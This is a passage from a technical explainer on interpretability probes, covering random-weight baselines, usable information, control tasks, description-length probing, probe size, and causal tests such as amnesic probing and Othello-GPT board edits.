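Real labels, however, usually follow from the input by some rule. A probe that has learned the rule itself does as well on new examples as one that reads off a result the network has computed. A probe can also learn a different rule that gives the right labels only because of how the data was collected, and held-out examples from the same collection won't reveal the mistake.

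*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes an example from research on probes trained to detect, from a model's activations, whether the model saw a certain text during training. In WikiMIA, a benchmark for this task, the texts the models saw are older than the texts they did not see, so the two groups differ in topic and style, and a classifier with no access to the model can separate them well. One published probing method scored 69.8 on WikiMIA, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. It scored only 54.0 and 51.9 on models that researchers had deliberately trained on part of a dataset, where the seen and unseen texts came from the same source and did not differ in age.

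### Probes on networks with random weights

If a probe does equally well on a network with random weights, its accuracy does not come from what the trained network learned. Zhang and Bowman made this comparison in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) for LSTMs, the type of network that most language researchers used before transformers. They trained some LSTMs on tasks including translation and predicting the next word, and left others with random weights. They then trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on each network's activations, using up to about 50,000 newspaper sentences.

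The probes predicted each word's part of speech (45 kinds) or its supertag (1,327 kinds), a more detailed label that describes how the word combines with its neighbours. As a further baseline, the researchers gave each word its most frequent label in the training data. The table shows percentage accuracy for the first layer of the untrained network and the best layer of the best language model.

| | Parts of speech, all training data | Parts of speech, 1% of the data | Supertags, all training data | Supertags, 1% of the data |
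|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label for the word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Probe on untrained network | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Probe on language model | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the probe on the language model beat the most-frequent-label rule by 7.1 points on parts of speech, and the probe on the untrained network beat it by 3.9. With 1% of the data, the probe on the untrained network did worse than the rule, while the probe on the language model lost only about 2 points.

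Zhang and Bowman suspected that random layers preserve the identity of neighbouring words, so that a probe with enough examples can memorise combinations of words and their labels. They tested this by training probes to identify a word several places away, and the untrained networks did better than all the trained ones. Training had made it harder to recover individual words, although it made grammatical information easier to recover. How trained and untrained networks compare can also depend on how much data the probe is trained on. Someone who tried only the full dataset might have concluded that training the network contributed little.

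*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The proposed test trains the same kind of probe on the real network and on $B$ copies with random weights, then computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

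With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is just under 0.01.

The researchers applied this test to linear probes that used BERT's activations to classify sentences from film reviews as favourable or not. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. The real network's advantage grew in later layers, so an experiment with more than 1,000 sentences might have found a significant difference. For parts of speech, probes on the real network did significantly better only in the middle layers.

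A third experiment tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produce in Pythia-160M. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. A linear probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and a probe on the output of the random layers still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Most of the information about location was already in the embeddings, but a researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited it to the layers.

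If a probe does clearly better on a trained network than on one with random weights, then training made the property easier to extract. Training can do this as a by-product, as it did in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, so the result does not show that the network computes the property for any purpose.

### Information that a limited readout can use

Mutual information cannot describe the difference between a trained language model and a random one, because both preserve the whole text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that can. It starts from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that somebody is allowed to use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor $f$ takes data $z$ and assigns a probability to every possible value of $Y$. Its error on an example is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the true value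 $y$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average error that predictors in the set can approach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(y \mid z)\big].$$

Usable information is the reduction in error compared with predictors from the same set that receive no data:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing the data can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could break the code, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text. For a reader who cannot break the code, the encrypted text has almost no usable information, and decryption creates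 it. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

The AND network does something similar on a small scale. The table compares the two measures for XOR, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of linear probes.

| Where the probe reads | Mutual information with XOR | Information usable by a linear probe |
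|---|---|---|
| The two inputs | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The three hidden units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The network's answer | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |

The first row contains a zero even though a linear rule on the two inputs can get three of the four cases right. The best linear probe gives every case a probability of one half, because a linear probe that favours some answers over others loses at least as much on the cases it gets wrong as it gains on the rest.

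The probes on ResNet-50 can be understood in the same way. No layer can have added information about the label, but the probes improved with depth because a linear probe could use more of the information that was already there. Mao and colleagues describe language model training similarly, saying that the mutual information between activations and answers can stay about the same while the usable information rises.

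Usable information is also easier to measure. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates from a sample approach the true value as the sample grows, provided that $\mathcal{V}$ is not too rich. Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, as Pimentel and colleagues' results show. They compared BERT with fastText, which represents a word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. They assumed that BERT's activations determine the word, so the activations must carry at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's list does. But in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was lower, although they trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best. So the estimates measured how much those probes could learn from the available data. The researchers concluded that the field should define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

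Under the new measure, how much information the activations carry depends on $\mathcal{V}$. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. It trained two kinds of probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to a multiple-choice question while the model was still reasoning. A linear probe on the activations at a single token was right 31.85% of the time, slightly better than chance. An attention probe, which learns how to weigh and combine activations from many tokens, was right 87.98% of the time.

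Mathematics alone does not determine which set of readouts is right. To explain the original network, it is reasonable to choose readouts that resemble the operations of its later layers, because the result then concerns information the network itself could use. This is a common argument for linear probes, since a layer begins by computing weighted sums. But a transformer's attention layers also combine activations from different tokens, so by this standard a linear probe on one token was too weak a test of what DeepSeek-R1 could use.

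## How much of the answer the readout worked out for itself

An attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers far better than a linear probe did, but a more flexible probe can also compute more of the answer itself. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about Hewitt and Liang's research, points out that a neural network can learn to label a camera's pictures without the camera having learned to recognise objects. Researchers can test how much a probe contributes by training it on labels that the original network could not have learned and seeing how well it does.

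### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang call such a test a control task. For parts of speech it works as follows:

1. Take every distinct word in the text and pick one of the 45 part-of-speech labels for it at random, giving common labels a higher chance.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the sentence. If "ran" gets label 10, it has label 10 in both "The cat ran quickly" and "The dog ran after".
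3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict these labels, and test it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract the result from the probe's accuracy on the real labels:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Because the labels are random, the network can't have learned them from training on language. A probe can only get them right by identifying the word from its activations and memorising its label. It can't do better than chance on words missing from its training sentences, which puts a ceiling on control accuracy.

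Low selectivity makes accuracy weak evidence for a readout, but it doesn't show that the readout is wrong. In the small AND network, a control task can treat each of the four input pairs as a "word" and give it a random label. A linear head on the hidden layer can fit all 16 labellings, so it scores 100% on every control task, and the XOR head has a selectivity of zero. That is a good reason to discount the XOR head's accuracy, which was guaranteed. But the head trained on AND labels also has a selectivity of zero, even though its weights match the network's own output layer exactly.

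### Two layers of ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their tests on ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers above its word embeddings. They compared linear probes with multilayer probes with one intermediate layer of 1,000 units. As a baseline, they used ELMo's trained word embeddings followed by an LSTM with random weights. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Activations | Linear: real task | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | Multilayer: real task | Multilayer: control | Multilayer: selectivity |
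|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On layer 1, the multilayer probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real labels, but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its small advantage on real labels could easily come from a greater capacity to memorize words.

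Several earlier studies had found that probes label parts of speech more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2, which suggests that layer 1 represents them better. A linear probe on layer 2 was 0.6 points less accurate than one on layer 1, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings, and that probes exploit this. "Bank" is usually a noun, so a probe that can identify the word can usually label it correctly. The Stanford NLP post says only that the result reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

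Selectivity also changes the comparison with the untrained LSTM. The multilayer probe was no more accurate on layer 2 (97.0%) than on random weights (97.1%). But probes on layer 2 were much worse at memorising words, so more of their accuracy must have come from something else in the activations.

However, the linear probe on the untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6 points. That LSTM had learned nothing about how words combine, so a fairly selective probe can succeed mostly by using what the word embeddings contain. High selectivity therefore does not show that the layers above the embeddings compute the property.

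### What selectivity leaves out

A control task measures one way a probe can contribute to the answer, which is by memorising a label for each word. A probe may also combine features according to a rule, even if it can't memorise thousands of words.

Hewitt and Liang found a possible example in the probes' mistakes. The multilayer probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as the company "Dataproducts", as plural, and the linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the multilayer probe separately detected that the word was a name and that it looked plural, then combined the two. If so, the probe computed the label "plural name" itself rather than finding that category in ELMo.

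Selectivity also describes a type of probe on a given layer, not the particular function that the probe learned. Training the same reporter architecture could produce either the direct translator or the human simulator. Training that architecture afresh on a control task's random labels would therefore give one control accuracy that applies to both. Since the two reporters also agree on every case that people can label, their selectivities would be identical.

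### Counting bits instead of errors

Accuracy measures how well a probe ends up doing and ignores how hard it was to get there. In Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, both count. The method imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both already have a good probe $p$, the labels cost

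$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

bits, which is little if the probe gives the true labels high probabilities. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must include the cost of getting one to him.

One way to do this is the online code. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression, and both of them train the same probe on it. Alice uses this probe to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

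$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. In the experiments on ELMo, the first block was 0.1% of about 950,000 words, and each later block roughly doubled the amount sent. A probe that learns from few examples starts saving bits early. A probe that has to memorise each word separately pays almost the full price whenever a new word appears.

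The other way is the variational code, in which Alice sends the weights themselves, using only as much precision as each one needs:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[L(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and $L(\theta)$ is the code length of the labels, given by the first formula above, once both have a probe with weights $\theta$. The first term is the code length of the probe, which grows as $\beta$ moves away from $\alpha$. The second is the average code length of the labels.

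Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two intermediate layers of 1,000 units. The table shows the online code lengths in kilobits. Sending the labels without any learning would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Activations | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
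| ELMo layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones. This makes sense, because a random label depends only on the word, while a real part of speech can depend on the sentence. But the random labels took 1.75 times as many bits to encode with the online code and 1.6 times as many with the variational code, since the probe had to learn them one word at a time. Of ten probe designs tested on the embeddings, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but the random labels never took fewer bits to encode.

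With this method, real labels have a shorter code on ELMo's layer 1 than on layer 2, which appears to contradict Hewitt and Liang. But easily recognisable words can produce a short code, just as they can produce high accuracy. Layer 2 still does better when compared with the control task, because random labels took 6.2 times as many bits as real ones on layer 2 and 5.4 times as many on layer 1. Description length measures effort better than accuracy does, but it still needs a control.

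The two codes usually agree, but not always. Voita and Titov also compared the trained ELMo with a version whose weights above the embeddings were random. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained second layer had a shorter online code than the random one (55 kilobits against 65) but a longer variational code (56.8 against 54.3).

### The dispute over probe size

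Small probes have little capacity to memorise labels or carry out their own computations, so their success depends more on the network. However, a small probe may miss a property that the network stores in a form only a larger probe can read, leading a researcher to conclude wrongly that the property is absent.

Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on grammatically. In the control task, every occurrence of a given word followed the same rule, pointing to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their activations with a single matrix, was right 89.0% of the time and had a selectivity of 6.6 points. A larger, multilayer probe was right 92.3% of the time but did better still on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7 points.

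The researchers then tried several ways of constraining the probes and picked settings that increased selectivity. The best multilayer probe was still 92.8% accurate, compared with 91.0% for the bilinear one. They concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the information about sentence structure.

Results on Othello-GPT support both sides. Only nonlinear probes could reliably tell black discs from white ones, so a researcher who insisted on linear probes would have missed the network's representation of the board. But when Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether a disc belonged to the current player, it did very well. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. This has the same structure as XOR, which no linear probe can compute from separate representations of whose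 disc it is and whose turn it is. The nonlinear probe therefore probably computed the colour itself from information that the network stored in another form.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most common way to restrain probes, but it reduced the selectivity of a probe with two intermediate layers from 4.2 to 3.4 points on parts of speech. Shrinking the intermediate layer of a probe with only one such layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, raising selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points while lowering accuracy by only 0.1.

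*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) describes a compromise from earlier work, which is to consider every probe that is the most accurate for its level of complexity. This avoids an arbitrary choice of size, but the resulting curve of accuracies doesn't show which point on it describes the network. Adding a complexity penalty to a reporter's training raises the same problem, since someone has to decide how heavy the penalty should be.

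### Probes that copy a component of the network

To learn what a component of the original network could extract from the activations it receives, Pimentel and colleagues suggest using a probe with the same architecture as that component. This gives a linear probe for the last layer of a classifier, but a different kind of probe for other components.

They tried the idea on attention heads, the components that combine information from different words in a transformer. A head computes a weight for every pair of words $i$ and $j$:

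$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((K h_i)^\top Q h_j\big)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\big((K h_i)^\top Q h_{j'}\big)},$$

where $K$ and $Q$ are matrices that training normally sets along with the rest of the network. The probe uses the same formula with new matrices, trained so that high weights connect words that depend on each other grammatically. It assigns a probability to a whole sentence's dependency tree $a$ by multiplying the weights of its connections and dividing by the total for all possible trees:

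$$q(a \mid h) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j) \in a'} w_{ij}}.$$

On average, an English sentence carried an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe could extract up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but much less from an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture. When the researchers forced $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, as in some earlier probes, the best result was only 23 bits. So a probe smaller than the component can seriously underestimate how much information the component could extract.

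The estimate of 31.2 bits comes from a deep probe and could be too low. If it is, the smaller probes extracted a smaller share than it seems. A more basic limitation is that the probe has a head's architecture but not its weights. Pimentel and colleagues also tested the weights that BERT's own heads compute, and none of them closely resembled a dependency tree. Different heads might track different kinds of connection. If they don't, the experiment shows what a head could do after retraining on grammatical labels, and critics make a similar point about probes in general.

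### Choosing a control that fits the task

Researchers still debate these methods. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with separate sections on control tasks and probe complexity. But recent work often studies properties for which random labels on words would be the wrong control.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) put questions from 25 tasks to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B twice, asking once for step-by-step reasoning and once for just the answer. They then copied activations from one point in the reasoning into the answer-only run and recorded whether the model answered correctly. A linear probe had to predict this outcome from the copied activations, with the risk that it would learn about position instead. The labels depended on what the model did with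 the activations, so they were not simply a human description of the text.

The probes averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. However, activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by estimating how far into its reasoning the model was.

To check this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position in different questions. The control probe could still learn how often each position succeeds, but not which activations succeed there. The real probes beat these controls by 0.28 on average for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. All 50 differences were positive, and the smallest was 0.04, for Qwen on questions about causes. These results rule out position as the full explanation, but shuffling also breaks the link between a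 label and its question, so a probe that recognised easy questions would also beat its control.

Selectivity can be negative even when a network represents a property. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes for 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models. Selectivity was negative at all 19 points for two of the properties, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's dependency tree. The control labels depended only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations, while the real labels depended on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models learned, and that rise was informative even though the negative sign was not.

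For statistics about how common words and short sequences are, the problem was the opposite. Wang and colleagues kept the sequences in the training and test data separate, so the control probe had nothing useful to memorize. It did worse than always predicting the average, which gave it a negative score. Selectivity subtracts that score from the real probe's score, so it came out higher than the real probe's score, and sometimes higher than 1, the best score a probe can get.

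In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) also reject control tasks for their experiments because their training and test words are separate. They asked language models how often a letter occurs in a word, with 1, 2 and 3 as equally frequent answers. The models did little better than guessing, yet linear probes could read the count of most letters from the models' activations with high accuracy. No test word had appeared in the probes' training data, so a probe that had only memorised a count for each word would have had to guess.

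Datta and colleagues are right that Hewitt and Liang's control would be uninformative here, because control accuracy would fall to chance and selectivity would only restate the probe's accuracy. But the probe could still do some of the counting itself if the activations preserve the identity of each word's pieces. Different words can share pieces. Many end in "tion", for instance, and a probe could learn that this piece adds one "i". A word's letter count is the sum of the counts for its pieces, and a linear probe can compute that sum. Datta and colleagues also probed single pieces, with none shared between training and test data, and that experiment is less open to this objection. For whole words, a suitable control might assign each piece a random number and use each word's total as its label.

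### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

The same uncertainty arises when people train a whole language model rather than a probe. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes training that draws out an ability the model already has from training that teaches a new one. Test scores alone can't separate the two, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start at the same score and both improve with more data. The paper proposes measuring how much information about the task, in bits, training stores in the model's weights. If the model already has the ability, a few examples may be enough to bring it out.

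Probing experiments allow similar comparisons. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probes' training data to 1%, accuracy fell far more for probes on an untrained network than for those on a language model. The probes on the untrained network seem to have learned far more of the task from the labels.

The number of trained weights is another measure. Voita and Titov's variational code removes units that a probe does not need. On ELMo's first layer, the probe trained on real part-of-speech labels shrank from about 2.1 million weights to about 40,000. The probe trained on random labels kept about 307,000 and was still less accurate. Weight counts are most useful for comparing probes like these, which use the same activations and differ only in their labels.

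Mao and colleagues take a different approach and remove the labels from training altogether. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, a model writes several solutions, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Mao and colleagues instead decide each reward by a random draw, independent of the problem, the solution and everything that happened before. If $R$ is the reward, $C$ the correctness of the solution, $X$ the problem and $H$ the training history, then

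$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0.$$

The proof also covers all of training. If training were run twice with the same random draws but different answer keys, the model would produce the same solutions and receive the same rewards and weight updates, because no step uses the key. The final model therefore cannot have learned the correct answers from its rewards.

Random rewards can still help by accident, if the model happens to receive rewards for useful behaviour that it already shows some of the time. Mao and colleagues measure the average gain in accuracy,

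$$\Delta_{\text{rand}} = \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta_{\text{trained}})\big] - J(\theta_0),$$

where $J$ is accuracy on test problems, $\theta_0$ is the starting model and the average covers repeated training runs. They applied this to saved versions of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, using arithmetic word problems.

Early in OLMo-2's training, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than half a point on average. At the end of the main training phase, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points, from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Early in the next phase, which used more carefully selected text, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points on average, from 13.5%. On this account, the model could by then do much of the task but rarely did so before it was trained with rewards.

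The last result is unstable. Four of the eight runs produced most of the gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from the later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8 points. Only three versions gained more than 10 points.

A further experiment makes it less likely that the gains came from rewarding better solutions. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the model, one from the end of the main phase and one from shortly afterwards, on the same solutions with the same random rewards. On solutions written by the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. On solutions written by the earlier version, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Since both versions trained on the same data each time, the difference between their gains must come from the models themselves.

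Even when rewards are random, the model can get help from information in the prompt. In one test, the researchers replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematical problem step by step. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. Choosing the best run also requires the correct answers, so the average gains are better evidence of what a model can do without labels.

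Mao and colleagues accept that the cause could be superficial. The model may only have learned to write out its answers more reliably, which would be a real improvement but not evidence of deeper mathematical knowledge. Their method also changes the original network's weights, whereas a probe leaves them fixed. Their method can suggest that an ability was present before training, but it doesn't show which activations carry that ability or whether a particular readout has found them.

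## Whether the original network uses what the readout finds

A simple probe that beats a suitable control has probably found something the activations already contained, but the original network may not use it. To explain the network, the feature a readout finds must also help produce the network's behaviour.

Let $h'$ be the activations $h = t(x)$ with only the feature's value changed. If the network uses the feature, $o(h')$ should differ from $o(h)$ in the way the new value implies. No number of labelled examples can show whether the network uses the feature, because a probe's accuracy does not depend on $o$.

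### A causal condition on knowledge

Christiano and colleagues need a criterion like this because their reporter is supposed to convey what the predictor knows. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list informal signs that, taken together, would strongly suggest that a model $M$ knows some fact $Z$ about the world. One sign is that a feature of $M$'s computation is robustly correlated with $Z$ and "that correlation is causally responsible for M achieving a lower loss". They do not consider any of the signs necessary for knowledge, and they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary model.

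Probes test the first half of this condition. The second half requires more than an effect on the output. Suppose that robbers come to the SmartVault only at night and the predictor has a feature for darkness. This feature correlates with robbery, and changing it would change the predicted video. But it lowers the loss because it tracks darkness, so it is not evidence that the predictor represents robbers.

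A measure from Wang and colleagues comes close to the condition about loss without changing any activations. They compute the gradient $g$, which describes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each activation, and then the share of it that lies in the subspace $U$ spanned by a probe's directions:

$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^\top g \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g \rVert^2}.$$

They compare this share with what a random subspace of the same size would capture, and subtract the result for a probe trained on a control task. Very early in the training of Pythia-1B, the difference was near zero. From step 64 of 143,000 onwards, it was positive in 90% of measurements, so the loss was usually more sensitive along the probes' directions than expected from the controls. For parts of speech, the difference peaked early and then fell, although probes could still read the property. The positive differences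 make it likely that the model's predictions depend on something in those subspaces. They don't show that it lowers the loss because it correlates with the property, and a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

### Properties that the task does not need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* tested whether a property must be useful for a network's task for a probe to detect it accurately. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Out of 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help a network choose between answers. They trained other networks on an equally large sample in which tense varied, then trained probes to tell past from present in both sets of networks.

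For one LSTM design, the probes were right 81.04% of the time on networks that could not have used tense and 81.14% of the time on the others. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the other three designs, the gap was at most 2 points. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When the researchers started that LSTM from random embeddings and trained it on the full collection, the probes' accuracy fell from 78% to 63%.

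Tense may be of little use in the full collection too, which would make the equal scores unsurprising. The researchers' artificial task avoids this problem. The network had to determine whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. In half of the strings, chosen at random, the researchers inserted a c somewhere after the first letter. The network solved the task perfectly, so the c cannot have affected its answers. Yet a classifier trained on the network's activations detected whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the network did not use.

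### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, started from a trained network instead, removed a property from its activations and measured the damage. They used BERT, which predicts words from their context, and worked on its last layer as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's directions from the activations. For a single direction $w$, this means computing

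$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w,$$

which leaves nothing along $w$.

3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a new probe does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run BERT's own word-prediction layer on the result.

Removing many directions does damage regardless of what they represent, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They also gave the true labels back to the network, retrained its prediction layer and checked whether its accuracy recovered. The table shows percentages for a test in which the input included the word BERT had to predict, which is why BERT's normal accuracy is so high.

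| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right: intact | Words right: random directions removed | Words right: property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

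Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. Accuracy recovered fully when the researchers restored the part-of-speech labels. BERT also confused parts of speech more often after the removal. In a further test with the predicted words hidden, it predicted a noun or verb in place of 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the removal, and 3,982 afterwards. In one sentence, it replaced "and" with "rotate". This is good evidence that BERT's last step uses something closely tied to parts of speech.

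For the start of a phrase, by contrast, the probe was fairly accurate, but removing the property did no harm. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal across the six properties they tested, though six is a small number. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the words were hidden, removing this property mattered most at layers 5 and 7, although the effect was small. So a null result at one layer applies only to the computation after that layer.

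The researchers also conclude that grammatical dependencies matter for predicting words, but their controls barely support this. To erase the dependency information, they had to remove nearly the whole layer, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. When the words were hidden, both removals left BERT with the same accuracy, 4.67%.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Many kinds of damage could make a network worse at its task. Changing a feature's value is a more demanding test, because the new value implies particular new behaviour. Li and colleagues made this kind of edit when they flipped discs in Othello-GPT, since each flip changes which moves are legal.

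They tested these edits on 1,000 positions where the altered board could arise in play and 1,000 where it could not. Judged by the altered boards, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position in the first set and 2.59 in the second before the edits, and 0.12 and 0.06 after them. No transcript leads to the boards in the second set, so the network cannot have memorised the right moves for them. General damage to the network might suppress some moves, but it would hardly ever produce the correct list for an impossible board.

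Nanda and colleagues also used linear edits to remove a disc, which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. They found another direction for whether the latest move had flipped a disc. Subtracting it reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so this direction carries only part of what the network uses.

These results show that the network uses something that changes with the board, but not that it uses the concept the probe was trained to detect. Edits based on colour worked about as well as edits based on ownership, since turning a black disc white at any given move also changes which player it belongs to. Nanda and colleagues therefore needed other evidence that ownership describes the network better. They had the success of their linear probe, and they also found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

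An edit can also succeed when the network has another way to reach its answer. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which a probe first got the whole board right with the layer at which the network first had all the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move on, the moves sometimes came first, and did so more often as the game went on. The researchers suspect that simpler rules suffice when few squares are empty. Editing the board in late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors per position. The network evidently uses its representation of the board in these positions but doesn't rely on it for every move.

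### Removing XOR from the AND network

The small AND network shows exactly what a removal does. Its XOR head reads the direction $w = (1, 1, -2)$, and for every input $w \cdot h$ is the XOR of the two inputs. Since $w \cdot w = 6$, removing the direction gives

$$h' = h - \frac{\text{XOR}}{6}\,(1, 1, -2).$$

| Inputs | Hidden units before | Hidden units after | Network's answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
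| 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (−1/6, 5/6, 1/3) | 0 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (5/6, −1/6, 1/3) | 0 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

The third unit rises from 0 to 1/3 on two inputs. The output layer returns 1 only if this unit is above 0.5, so all four outputs stay the same.

No linear readout can now recover XOR, even after retraining. The midpoint between the two altered points is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which also lies on the line between the two unaltered points, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). A linear readout that gives both altered points a high score must give this midpoint a high score, and one that gives both unaltered points a low score must give it a low score, so no linear readout can do both. A nonlinear readout still works, because $(h'_1 - h'_2)^2$ equals XOR for all four inputs. The removal therefore eliminated only the linear form of the information.

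The experiment gives the right verdict, which is that the network does not use the XOR head's direction to produce its answers.

Removing the direction the output layer does read, $(0, 0, 1)$, sets the third unit to 0 for every input, so the network gets the pair (1, 1) wrong. A new linear readout can still recover AND perfectly from the first two units by checking whether their sum is above 1.5.

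### Why removing one direction is not enough

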